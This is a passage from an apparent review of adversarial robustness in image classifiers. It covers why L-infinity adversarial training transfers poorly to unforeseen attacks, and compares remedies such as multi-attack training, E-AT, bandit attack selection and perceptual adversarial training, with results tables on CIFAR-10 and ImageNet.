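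Features may not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that exploit brittle but predictive features from attacks that do not directly use such features, and argue that researchers should measure the two weaknesses separately. An explanation based on which features survive an attack applies most naturally to the first kind of attack.

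### Fitting the training attack too closely

A network may also learn to resist the attacks used in training without becoming stable in general. Good evidence for this comes from changing the attack size. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that ordinary adversarially trained networks lose substantial accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack size differs from the one used in training. As the mismatch grows, the networks' internal representations of the classes become fragmented.

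For attack types, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derived a bound on how much worse a network can do under a new attack. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into an answer. T(x) is the set of all images that the new attacker can make from x. The variation of h is the largest distance between the features of any two images in this set, averaged over the data:

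$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{x_1,\,x_2\in T(x)}\left\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\right\|_2$$

If S is the set of changes used in training, the bound is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The left side is the extra worst-case loss under the new attack. On the right, σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The most damaging image in S and the most damaging image in T both belong to T, so their features can differ by at most the variation, and their losses can differ by at most ρσ times the variation.

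L-infinity training lowers the loss on the perturbations used in training but does not directly limit how far other perturbations move the network's features. The network can therefore do well against the training attack even if its features change a lot under a new one.

The bound assumes that T contains S, so the new attacker can do everything the old one could and more, and that the final classifier and the loss change at limited rates. A developer who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T), so Dai and colleagues also assume that there is an "expansion function", a function that turns the variation on S into an upper limit on the variation on T. They prove that one exists between Lp balls for certain linear feature extractors, but for neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, a straight line with a fairly small slope was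 enough to limit the variation on larger L-infinity and L2 sets. They did not check this for rotations or warps.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. High variation makes failure possible but not certain, because features can move a long way without changing the predicted class.

Their experiments give more direct evidence that models with similar accuracy under the training attack can differ widely under other attacks. Adding a penalty on variation to L-infinity training barely changed a ResNet-18's accuracy under the training attack (47.5% without the penalty and 48.8% with it). But its union accuracy, which also covered larger L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring, rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 10 points.

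### A bias towards coarse patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested which frequencies networks are sensitive to by adding one wave pattern at a time, always with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images.

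The ordinary network made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust to high-frequency perturbations but somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. This low-frequency disadvantage was larger with random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, where the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

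Yin and colleagues then tested both networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of the ImageNet-C set of common defects. The table shows selected results as percentages, averaged over five severity levels.

| Defect | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
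| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 |

Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. The pattern therefore fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies. But the adversarially trained network is 9 points less accurate than the standard one even on clean images, and of the study's 15 defects, only fog widens that gap on average. For contrast changes, the harm is clear only at the highest severity, where an earlier study cited by Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

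One likely cause is the kind of perturbation used in training. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do. A network can learn to ignore high-frequency content with little loss of accuracy, because photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. They also found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies.

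Frequency does not fully explain transfer. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this to the noise destroying the natural statistics of images, and says that robustness to low-frequency defects is less straightforward to achieve than robustness to high-frequency ones.

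Frequency also fails to explain the L1 results. A change to a single pixel contains every frequency equally, as random noise does on average. Adversarial training helps against random noise, including noise that sets scattered pixels to extreme values, yet L-infinity-trained models remain weak against L1 attacks. The frequency explanation works best for fog and similar overlays.

### Ignoring changes that matter

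A network can also become too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the correct label changes but the network's output does not. If an attacker redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3, the network has made a mistake.

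Robustness fails to transfer because Lp norms measure visual similarity badly. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A network that treats all changes of that size alike will get one of these cases wrong. If the training radius is small, harmless changes beyond it may still fool the network. A large radius includes changes that alter the correct label, so training teaches the network to ignore them.

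A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

To test the idea on MNIST, they matched each of 100 digits with the training image of another class that was closest to it after small rotations and shifts. They then changed the digit towards that image as far as the L-infinity limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

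| L-infinity limit | Automatic attack succeeded | Handmade attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the automatically generated examples at 0.3 that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained on L-infinity noise of 0.3 agreed 0% of the time. These percentages come from a small number of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at different radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even training at radii below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than an undefended one.

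A mathematical guarantee does not prevent this failure. One network is proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its labels matched people's on 63% of all 100 automatic examples at that limit, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the right answer only if the original label still applies to the changed image.

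These networks do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains features that are both robust and misleading. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and survives L-infinity noise of 0.4, but a person would not call a digit an 8 because it has many bright pixels. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

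Excessive invariance explains why developers can't fix the transfer problem by enlarging the L-infinity ball. A ball large enough to include a one-pixel shift across a sharp edge would also include pictures of other objects. Excessive invariance is a weaker explanation for failures at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, because the studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite found that changes become meaningful to people at 25/255 to 32/255.

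### Does the failure need explaining at all?

L-infinity training optimizes only for robustness inside the ball, so one could argue that failures outside it need no explanation. Tramèr and Boneh similarly consider it somewhat unfair to accuse the Mądry MNIST model of overfitting, because it does exactly what it was trained to do. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise describes the norm ball as a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

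L-infinity training helps against some attacks outside the ball but can weaken networks against others. It helped greatly against recolouring in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, but Engstrom and colleagues found that it made an MNIST network more vulnerable to shifts. The objection is right that no guarantee has been broken, but the lack of a guarantee cannot explain this difference. Neither attack was part of the training, so something about what the networks learned must account for it.

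### Which evidence separates the explanations?

The clearest comparison is between smooth warping and rotations or shifts, which all move image content. Sun and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 with increasing numbers of PGD steps, which made them more robust to L-infinity noise. Accuracy rose steadily under smooth warping but tended to fall under rotations and shifts. Overfitting to noise would not by itself improve robustness to warping. An explanation based on learned features fits better, because networks trained against noise and those trained against warping both rely on outlines, unlike networks trained against rotations. However, this does not prove that the features cause the difference, and the gradient-based rotation attack may have missed the worst angles.

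Fine-tuning experiments suggest that L-infinity-trained networks already contain much of what they need to resist perturbations in other norms. Croce and Hein fine-tuned such networks on several norms for three epochs and reached union accuracies competitive with those from full training on all the norms. The same fine-tuning worked much less well on an ordinary network. If robustness to each norm needed entirely separate features, three epochs would probably not be enough. Part of the L1 weakness therefore seems to come from a training objective that does not include L1 perturbations.

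### Is the conflict unavoidable on natural images?

No theorem or experiment covered here shows that the conflict between robustness to L-infinity and to other perturbations is unavoidable on real images, and several results suggest that it is much milder there than on artificial data. If Tramèr and Boneh's theorems for artificial data carried over to real images, a single classifier could average at most 50% accuracy under L1 and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, their network trained on both attacks reached 62.5% under L1 and 65.7% under L-infinity, only 4 to 5 points below the networks trained on one attack each.

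The contrast is even greater for noise and rotations on MNIST. One of Rowe and colleagues' networks scored 92.5% under L-infinity noise and 95.0% under rotations and shifts, while networks trained against only one of the two scored 92.7% and 97.5%, respectively. Kamath and colleagues also improved both kinds of robustness at once by training on gradually harder noise and rotations.

Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple way to avoid any loss of average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a program could send pictures with these areas to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on noise. This would give an average accuracy of about 77%, compared with at most 73% for their jointly trained networks. The method relies on a flaw in the attack and might fail if the attacker combined rotation with noise, but it shows that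 ordinary joint training can miss a solution that exists.

Tramèr and Boneh found that for most images, their jointly trained networks resisted either all the attacks or none. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly. If the two attacks required conflicting features for each image, the networks should often have resisted one attack and failed against the other.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of different classes are always far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to a certain radius. The theorem covers a single distance measure, but a similar argument works for several attacks at once. If no altered image could have come from originals of two different classes, a classifier can give each altered image the label of its original. The artificial data break this condition, because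 attacks on the two classes produce identical inputs. Photographs seem to meet it in most cases, since people in the study by Kaufmann and colleagues correctly labelled 91% of the attacked images.

Even if a classifier robust to both attacks exists, training may not find it. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but did far worse on test images under attack. They suspect that the networks memorised images because training did not find features robust to both attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. If so, more data or better training could reduce the conflict on natural images, though nobody has shown by how much.

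## Do larger models or broader training close the gap?

Larger models and broader training both narrow the gap, but neither closes it. The best network that Kaufmann and colleagues tested on ImageNet-UA in 2023 labels 27.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 91% for people. Training on several attacks at once protects well against those attacks but much less against others. Perceptual training, which limits attacks using an estimate of how different two images look to people, brings the largest gains against new types of attack. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it raises union accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly under every one of five attacks, from 0.5% to 32.5%.

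### Larger and better-pretrained networks

Most of the ImageNet results so far come from ResNet-50, a design from 2015. Newer networks do much better against unforeseen attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. It includes UA2, the mean over all eight attacks, and five of the eight individual scores. Both L-infinity-trained networks used a training radius of 4/255.

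| Network | Clean | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 76.1 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity | 76.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 46.2 |

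ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. DINOv2 is a larger vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images.

L-infinity training seems to transfer better on a modern design and to reduce clean accuracy less. At a radius of 4/255, it raises a ResNet-50's UA2 by 6.3 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 12.2 points. With ordinary training, a ConvNeXt of the same size as the one in the table has a UA2 of 9.7% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, so L-infinity training raises UA2 by 12.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points. Other details of the training may also differ between these networks.

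Adversarial training and large-scale pretraining help against different attacks. The L-infinity-trained networks do best against JPEG and snow, and the two ordinary networks do best against warping, Gabor noise and coloured polygons.

DINOv2's lead is uncertain because stronger versions of the UA2 attacks might hurt it much more than the adversarially trained networks. Under L-infinity noise of 4/255, its accuracy is 15.3% against PGD but zero against stronger attacks. (Two of the paper's tables give the 15.3% figure. Another gives 27.7%, which is DINOv2's UA2 score and probably a copying error.) The PGD results also suggest that PGD is a weak attack on DINOv2, because accuracy falls only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the radius quadruples from 2/255 to 8/255. An effective attack should do far more damage at the larger radius. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 drops from 46.8% to 23.9% over the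 same range, and at 4/255 the stronger attacks lower its accuracy by only 5 points.

### How much do size and data add?

ConvNeXt comes in several sizes and two versions. The second version adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from unlabelled images. The table shows UA2 scores for networks with no adversarial training.

| Parameters | Version 1 | Version 2 |
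|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

Making the network seven times larger roughly doubles its score. The changes in version 2 add another 5 to 8 points at each size, and clean accuracy rises too. Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless find diminishing returns from size alone. Size hardly mattered with older designs. In the 2019 benchmark, Kang and colleagues measured an mUAR of 12.0 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 13.4 for the much larger ResNeXt-101.

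Adding a very large amount of training data helps. Pretraining the ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture, produced a larger gain without extra images. It raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Neither method replaces L-infinity adversarial training, which reaches about 42 on the same scale.

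Extra data and adversarial training also work well together. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues tested wide ResNets adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, using a set of generated images 1,000 times the size of the original dataset. At a training radius of 4/255, one such network had a UA2 of 51.5% and a clean accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 37.3% and 89.3% for a similar network trained only on the original images.

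Image mixing gives part of this benefit without new data. PixMix blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals. Adding it to L-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%, whereas most other remedies lower clean accuracy. All of these robustness gains are against unforeseen attacks, because the networks were trained on L-infinity noise or on no attack.

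### Architecture, pretraining and loss

Developers with little data usually fine-tune a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, two loss functions and three ways of fine-tuning, on six small datasets that include aircraft, flowers and satellite pictures. All the fine-tuning uses L-infinity noise of 4/255.

The tests include 23 types of perturbation. Twelve come from applying the four AutoAttack methods in each of the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and the other eleven are random defects such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. The guide groups these into four conditions and adds clean images as a fifth. It sums accuracy over the five conditions and six datasets, so a perfect score would be 30.

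The best network, a ConvNeXt-base, scored 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. Its main findings on each choice are:

- **Size.** Larger networks did better. The best medium-sized network averaged 55% and the best small one 53%.
- **Architecture.** A convolutional network came first on every dataset, ahead of the vision transformers. Among small networks, hybrids of the two designs did best.
- **Pretraining.** Ordinary supervised pretraining on a large dataset gave the best results after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Adversarial pretraining won when developers could afford only five epochs, or updated only the last layer.
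- **Loss.** TRADES beat standard adversarial training overall, especially in large networks. For transformers, the two were about equal.

Fine-tuning for longer made a large difference. The best score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than the best after five.

These results provide less evidence about unforeseen attacks than the number 23 suggests. Two fifths of the score comes from clean images and L-infinity noise, the attack used in training. The rest comes from L1 and L2 noise and random defects, and the score includes no optimised rotations, warps or recolourings. The L1 radius is 75, less than a third of the 255 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet. The guide includes no networks trained on L1 or L2 noise, so nobody can calculate a transfer gap from it.

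### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to train on every attack the developer can think of. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways of doing this. In both, the training program runs each attack A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> on each image. The "max" scheme then trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the "avg" scheme trains on all of them equally:

$$\text{max:}\;\; \max_{k}\,L(\theta,A_k(x),y) \qquad\qquad \text{avg:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_k(x),y)$$

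The max scheme targets union accuracy, and the avg scheme targets average accuracy. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two pairs of attacks. The last row gives the highest union accuracy a single network could reach if training on one attack never interfered with the other. It equals the lower of the two accuracies that separately trained networks achieve.

| Training | L-infinity and L1 noise | L-infinity noise and rotation-translation |
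|---|---|---|
| One attack only, best network | 53.1 | 8.7 |
| Both, avg scheme | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, max scheme | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Ceiling without interference | 66.2 | 71.0 |

Joint training closes most of the gap for attacks the developer knows about. For the first pair, the L-infinity-trained network alone has a union accuracy of 16.4%, and the max scheme raises union accuracy to within about 5 points of the ceiling.

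Adversarial training on several norms at once fails on MNIST, where a network trained on three norms reaches only about 50% accuracy against an attacker who can use any of them. Gradient masking is again part of the reason, because training seems to succeed once PGD can no longer find the network's mistakes. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead, which would take a lot of compute.

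The computation both schemes need grows in proportion to the number of attacks, because they run every attack on every image. Running two separately trained networks side by side is an unsafe shortcut, because the combination may resist neither attack.

### When the attacker mixes attacks

Joint training protects less well against Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack, which splits one allowance between two kinds of perturbation. The attack reduces the accuracy of the network trained on noise and rotations from 65.7% to 56.0%.

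Mixing two kinds of noise does much less damage, for reasons that are easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose the worst L-infinity change lowers the correct class's lead by 4 and the worst L1 change lowers it by 6. Half of each lowers it by 2 + 3 = 5, which is less than the L1 change alone. No blend can lower the lead more than the stronger of the two changes, so a linear classifier that resists both also resists every mixture. Deep networks are close to linear near an image, and the network trained on both kinds of noise loses only 3 points to the mixed attack.

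Tramèr and Boneh prove for their artificial data that an attack that combines noise with rotation is stronger than either alone, even against linear classifiers. Developers who want protection against such combined attacks probably have to train on them, as Rowe and colleagues did with some success.

### Adding a similar attack brings little

Joint training helps against new attacks only if the network learns something different from the added attack. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, using the max scheme. They compared these with networks trained on L2 alone, which did better on their benchmark than networks trained on L-infinity alone.

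| Training | Clean images | UAR under L-infinity noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, size 8, and L2, size 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |
| L-infinity, size 16, and L2, size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Joint training took twice the computation and raised the mUAR by at most 0.2 points. The network with the highest score also lost 8.4 points of clean accuracy. Combining L-infinity noise with less similar attacks gave worse results. Training on both L-infinity and L1 noise gave lower scores than training on L1 noise alone at the same size, and training on both L-infinity noise and elastic warps never matched training on moderate warps alone.

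The Meta Noise Generator, designed for robustness to several norms, is a small network that learns which noise to add to training pictures. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 51.1% for a wide ResNet trained this way, 11.3 points higher than with L-infinity training. Its clean accuracy was also 2.4 points higher. They did not test the method on ImageNet.

### Training on the two extreme norms

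Croce and Hein found a way to train a network against perturbations in three norms with about as much computation as training against one. Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only L-infinity and L1 perturbations. A network that is robust to both should also be robust to most L2 perturbations, by the geometric argument described earlier.

Each batch of images faces only one of the two attacks. When fine-tuning an existing network, the program chooses the attack at random but favours the one that currently causes more errors. If r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>∞</sub> are the recent training error rates under each attack, the probability of choosing L1 is

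$$P(L_1)=\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_\infty}$$

An L-infinity-trained network that fails on 90% of L1 attacks and 50% of L-infinity attacks would start with L1 noise in about 64% of batches. That share drops as its L1 errors fall.

The table compares E-AT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. "Random norm" picks one of the three norms for each batch. The method of Maini, Wong and Kolter tries a step in every norm at each stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging step. The times are for fine-tuning a ResNet-18.

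| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| Random norm | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| Avg scheme | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| Max scheme | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| Maini, Wong and Kolter | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

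E-AT comes within 2 points of the best union accuracy in about a third of the time the max scheme takes. Compared with L-infinity training, it lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and L-infinity robustness by 5 points.

Fine-tuning is so short that the method is also practical for networks that would take a great deal of compute to retrain. Three epochs raised the union accuracy of a very large L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network from 8.1% to 51.2%, though its accuracy under L-infinity noise fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of a small vision transformer (XCiT-S) from 2.7% to 26.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 4.8 points and its L-infinity accuracy by 5.3 points.

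### Does training on three norms help against anything else?

Croce and Hein also tested wide ResNets on eight attacks the models weren't trained against, none limited by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. One attack changes a few pixels by any amount, one repaints a small patch, one repaints a frame around the picture, and five come from Kang and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows results for seven of the attacks and for the union of all eight.

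| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| Few pixels | 0.1 | 7.3 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| **Union of all eight** | **0.0** | **2.0** | **15.9** |

E-AT raises union accuracy from 2.0% to 15.9%, and average accuracy over the eight attacks from 30.5% to 40.4%. The whole gain comes from the JPEG attack and the three attacks that can change part of the image by any amount. Those three closely resemble L1 noise, which E-AT trains on. Against fog, snow, Gabor noise and warping, E-AT does 1 to 3 points worse than L-infinity training. Training on more norms therefore improves robustness to perturbations similar to those trained on, but does not narrow the rest of the gap.

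### Choosing among 21 attacks

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend joint training to many more attack types by fine-tuning L-infinity-trained networks on 21 attacks. Three are L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, one is limited by how visibly it distorts the image, and 17 come from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection.

Researchers fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time, for three epochs each, and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on Lp noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to Lp noise. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the losses in robustness were larger than the gains. Fine-tuning on the pixelation attack even lowered accuracy under pixelation.

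Running all 21 attacks on every image would be far too slow, and choosing one at random can hit the same attack several times in a row, which may undo what the network learned about the others. Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. At each training step, their program scores the attacks as follows:

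1. An attack's score rises if recent training on it has lowered its own loss.
2. The score also rises if the losses under other attacks fell in the same period, and drops if they grew.
3. Attacks that the program has rarely chosen get a bonus, so that it keeps checking them.

The program then picks one attack at random, favoring those with higher scores, and trains on that attack alone. The team reports better overall robustness than earlier methods while using little compute. However, the 17 attacks include all eight used to calculate UA2, so good results on those eight measure robustness to known attacks. Testing how well a network trained this way handles unforeseen attacks would require a new set.

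### Perceptual training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, took a different approach. Instead of listing attacks, they let the attacker make any change that a person would hardly notice. Nobody can compute exactly what people notice, so they use the LPIPS distance as an estimate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both pictures through an image classifier and record the output of every layer. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers at every position.
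2. Scale each list to a length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of grid positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ(x) for each picture and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\left\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\right\|_2$$

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements to check this distance against human vision. People saw an original and an attacked picture for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across seven attack types at three sizes, the share of "different" answers correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with LPIPS computed from the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

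Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the standard min-max formula, but lets the attacker make any change with an LPIPS distance of at most ε.

For each batch, the attack uses gradients to alter the images so that the loss rises, with a penalty for any image whose LPIPS distance from its original exceeds ε. The training version skips the final projection to save time, so some altered images end up slightly outside this limit. Training then updates the network's weights on the altered images. One variant computes the distance with a fixed AlexNet, while the other uses the layers of the network being trained, so its distance measure changes as the network learns.

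### Results on five attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with perturbations that people found about equally noticeable. The warping attack is from Xiao and colleagues, and the recolouring attack is ReColorAdv. In each column, the last row gives the accuracy of a network trained on that column's attack.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
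|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, own layers | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| The tested attack | – | 55.7 | 41.0 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 69.3 | – |

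Under warping, the L-infinity-trained network trails the specialist by 60.7 points, while the PAT network that uses its own layers trails it by 14.0. The gap shrinks from 64.0 points to 21.8 for JPEG, and from 31.8 to 24.2 for recolouring. However, the PAT network is 9 points lower than the L-infinity-trained network in clean accuracy and 11 lower in L-infinity robustness.

PAT's advantage over L2 training is narrower. It does better against warping and recolouring, but about equally well against L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the L2-trained network has a mean accuracy of 31.5% on the four attacks it had not trained on, but the accuracies in their table for those attacks average 39.2%. The PAT network averages 48.6% on the same four. PAT therefore leads by about 9 points, not the 15 implied by the published means.

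On CIFAR-10, PAT matched training on all the test attacks. PAT using the classifier's own layers reached a union accuracy of 21.9% over L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring. The max scheme trained on all four reached 21.4% and took four times as long. The L-infinity-trained network reached only 1.0%. Compared with that network, PAT lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 82.4% and accuracy under L-infinity noise from 49.0% to 30.2%. The AlexNet variant had a higher union accuracy (27.8%), but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

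In these experiments, the network trained on recolouring scores 65.0% against recolouring and the L-infinity-trained one scores 54.5%, so the transfer gap is positive. Laidlaw and Feizi's earlier study found the reverse, with L-infinity training protecting CIFAR-10 networks against recolouring better than training on recolouring did.

### How well does perceptual training hold up?

PAT never trains on the five test attacks, but its training attack partly overlaps with them. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to L2 noise or warping was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, so training on that attack addresses many of the same vulnerabilities.

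The networks are also weak against the perceptual attack itself. They are trained with a fast version of it, and a slower, stronger version that searches for the best penalty weight reduces the two ImageNet networks' accuracy to 2.4% and 1.6%. An attacker who knows about LPIPS can therefore still fool them almost every time with changes that people find hard to see.

Later tests of PAT with other attacks gave mixed results. On Croce and Hein's eight attacks, a PAT network had a union accuracy of 8.0%, four times that of the L-infinity-trained network but half that of E-AT. It was the most robust of their networks against fog, at 53.5%. The comparison is not exact because the PAT network was a ResNet-50 and the others were wide ResNets.

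On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT, 25.0% for L2 training and 17.5% for L-infinity training. PAT's clean accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 71.6% for L2 training and 79.7% for L-infinity training. L2 training, which is simpler, thus provides most of PAT's advantage over L-infinity training on these eight attacks.

The perturbation limit used in training greatly affects the result. Dai and colleagues' 2022 study of unforeseen attacks lists results for AlexNet-based PAT on CIFAR-10 at two LPIPS limits. Union accuracy is 27.8% with a limit of 1 but only 2.1% with a limit of 0.5, hardly more than that of an L-infinity-trained network, because accuracy under warping drops from 64.5% to 5.8%.

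### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues' own method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to any form of adversarial training. It follows from their bound on losses under new attacks, which grows with how far an attacker can move the network's features. For each training image, a second search looks for the two altered copies x′ and x″ inside the training set S(x) whose features h differ most. The network then minimises

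$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',\,x''\in S(x)}\left\|h(x')-h(x'')\right\|_2$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is the penalty, with strength λ. The second search adds to the training time.

The table shows accuracy without and with the penalty. Larger noise means an L-infinity radius of 12/255. The union covers the training attack, larger noise, L2 noise with a radius of 1, warping and recolouring. The scores for larger noise and warping also count an image as wrong if the training attack fools the network. ImageNette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

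| Network and training | Clean | Training attack | Larger noise | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 28.7 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
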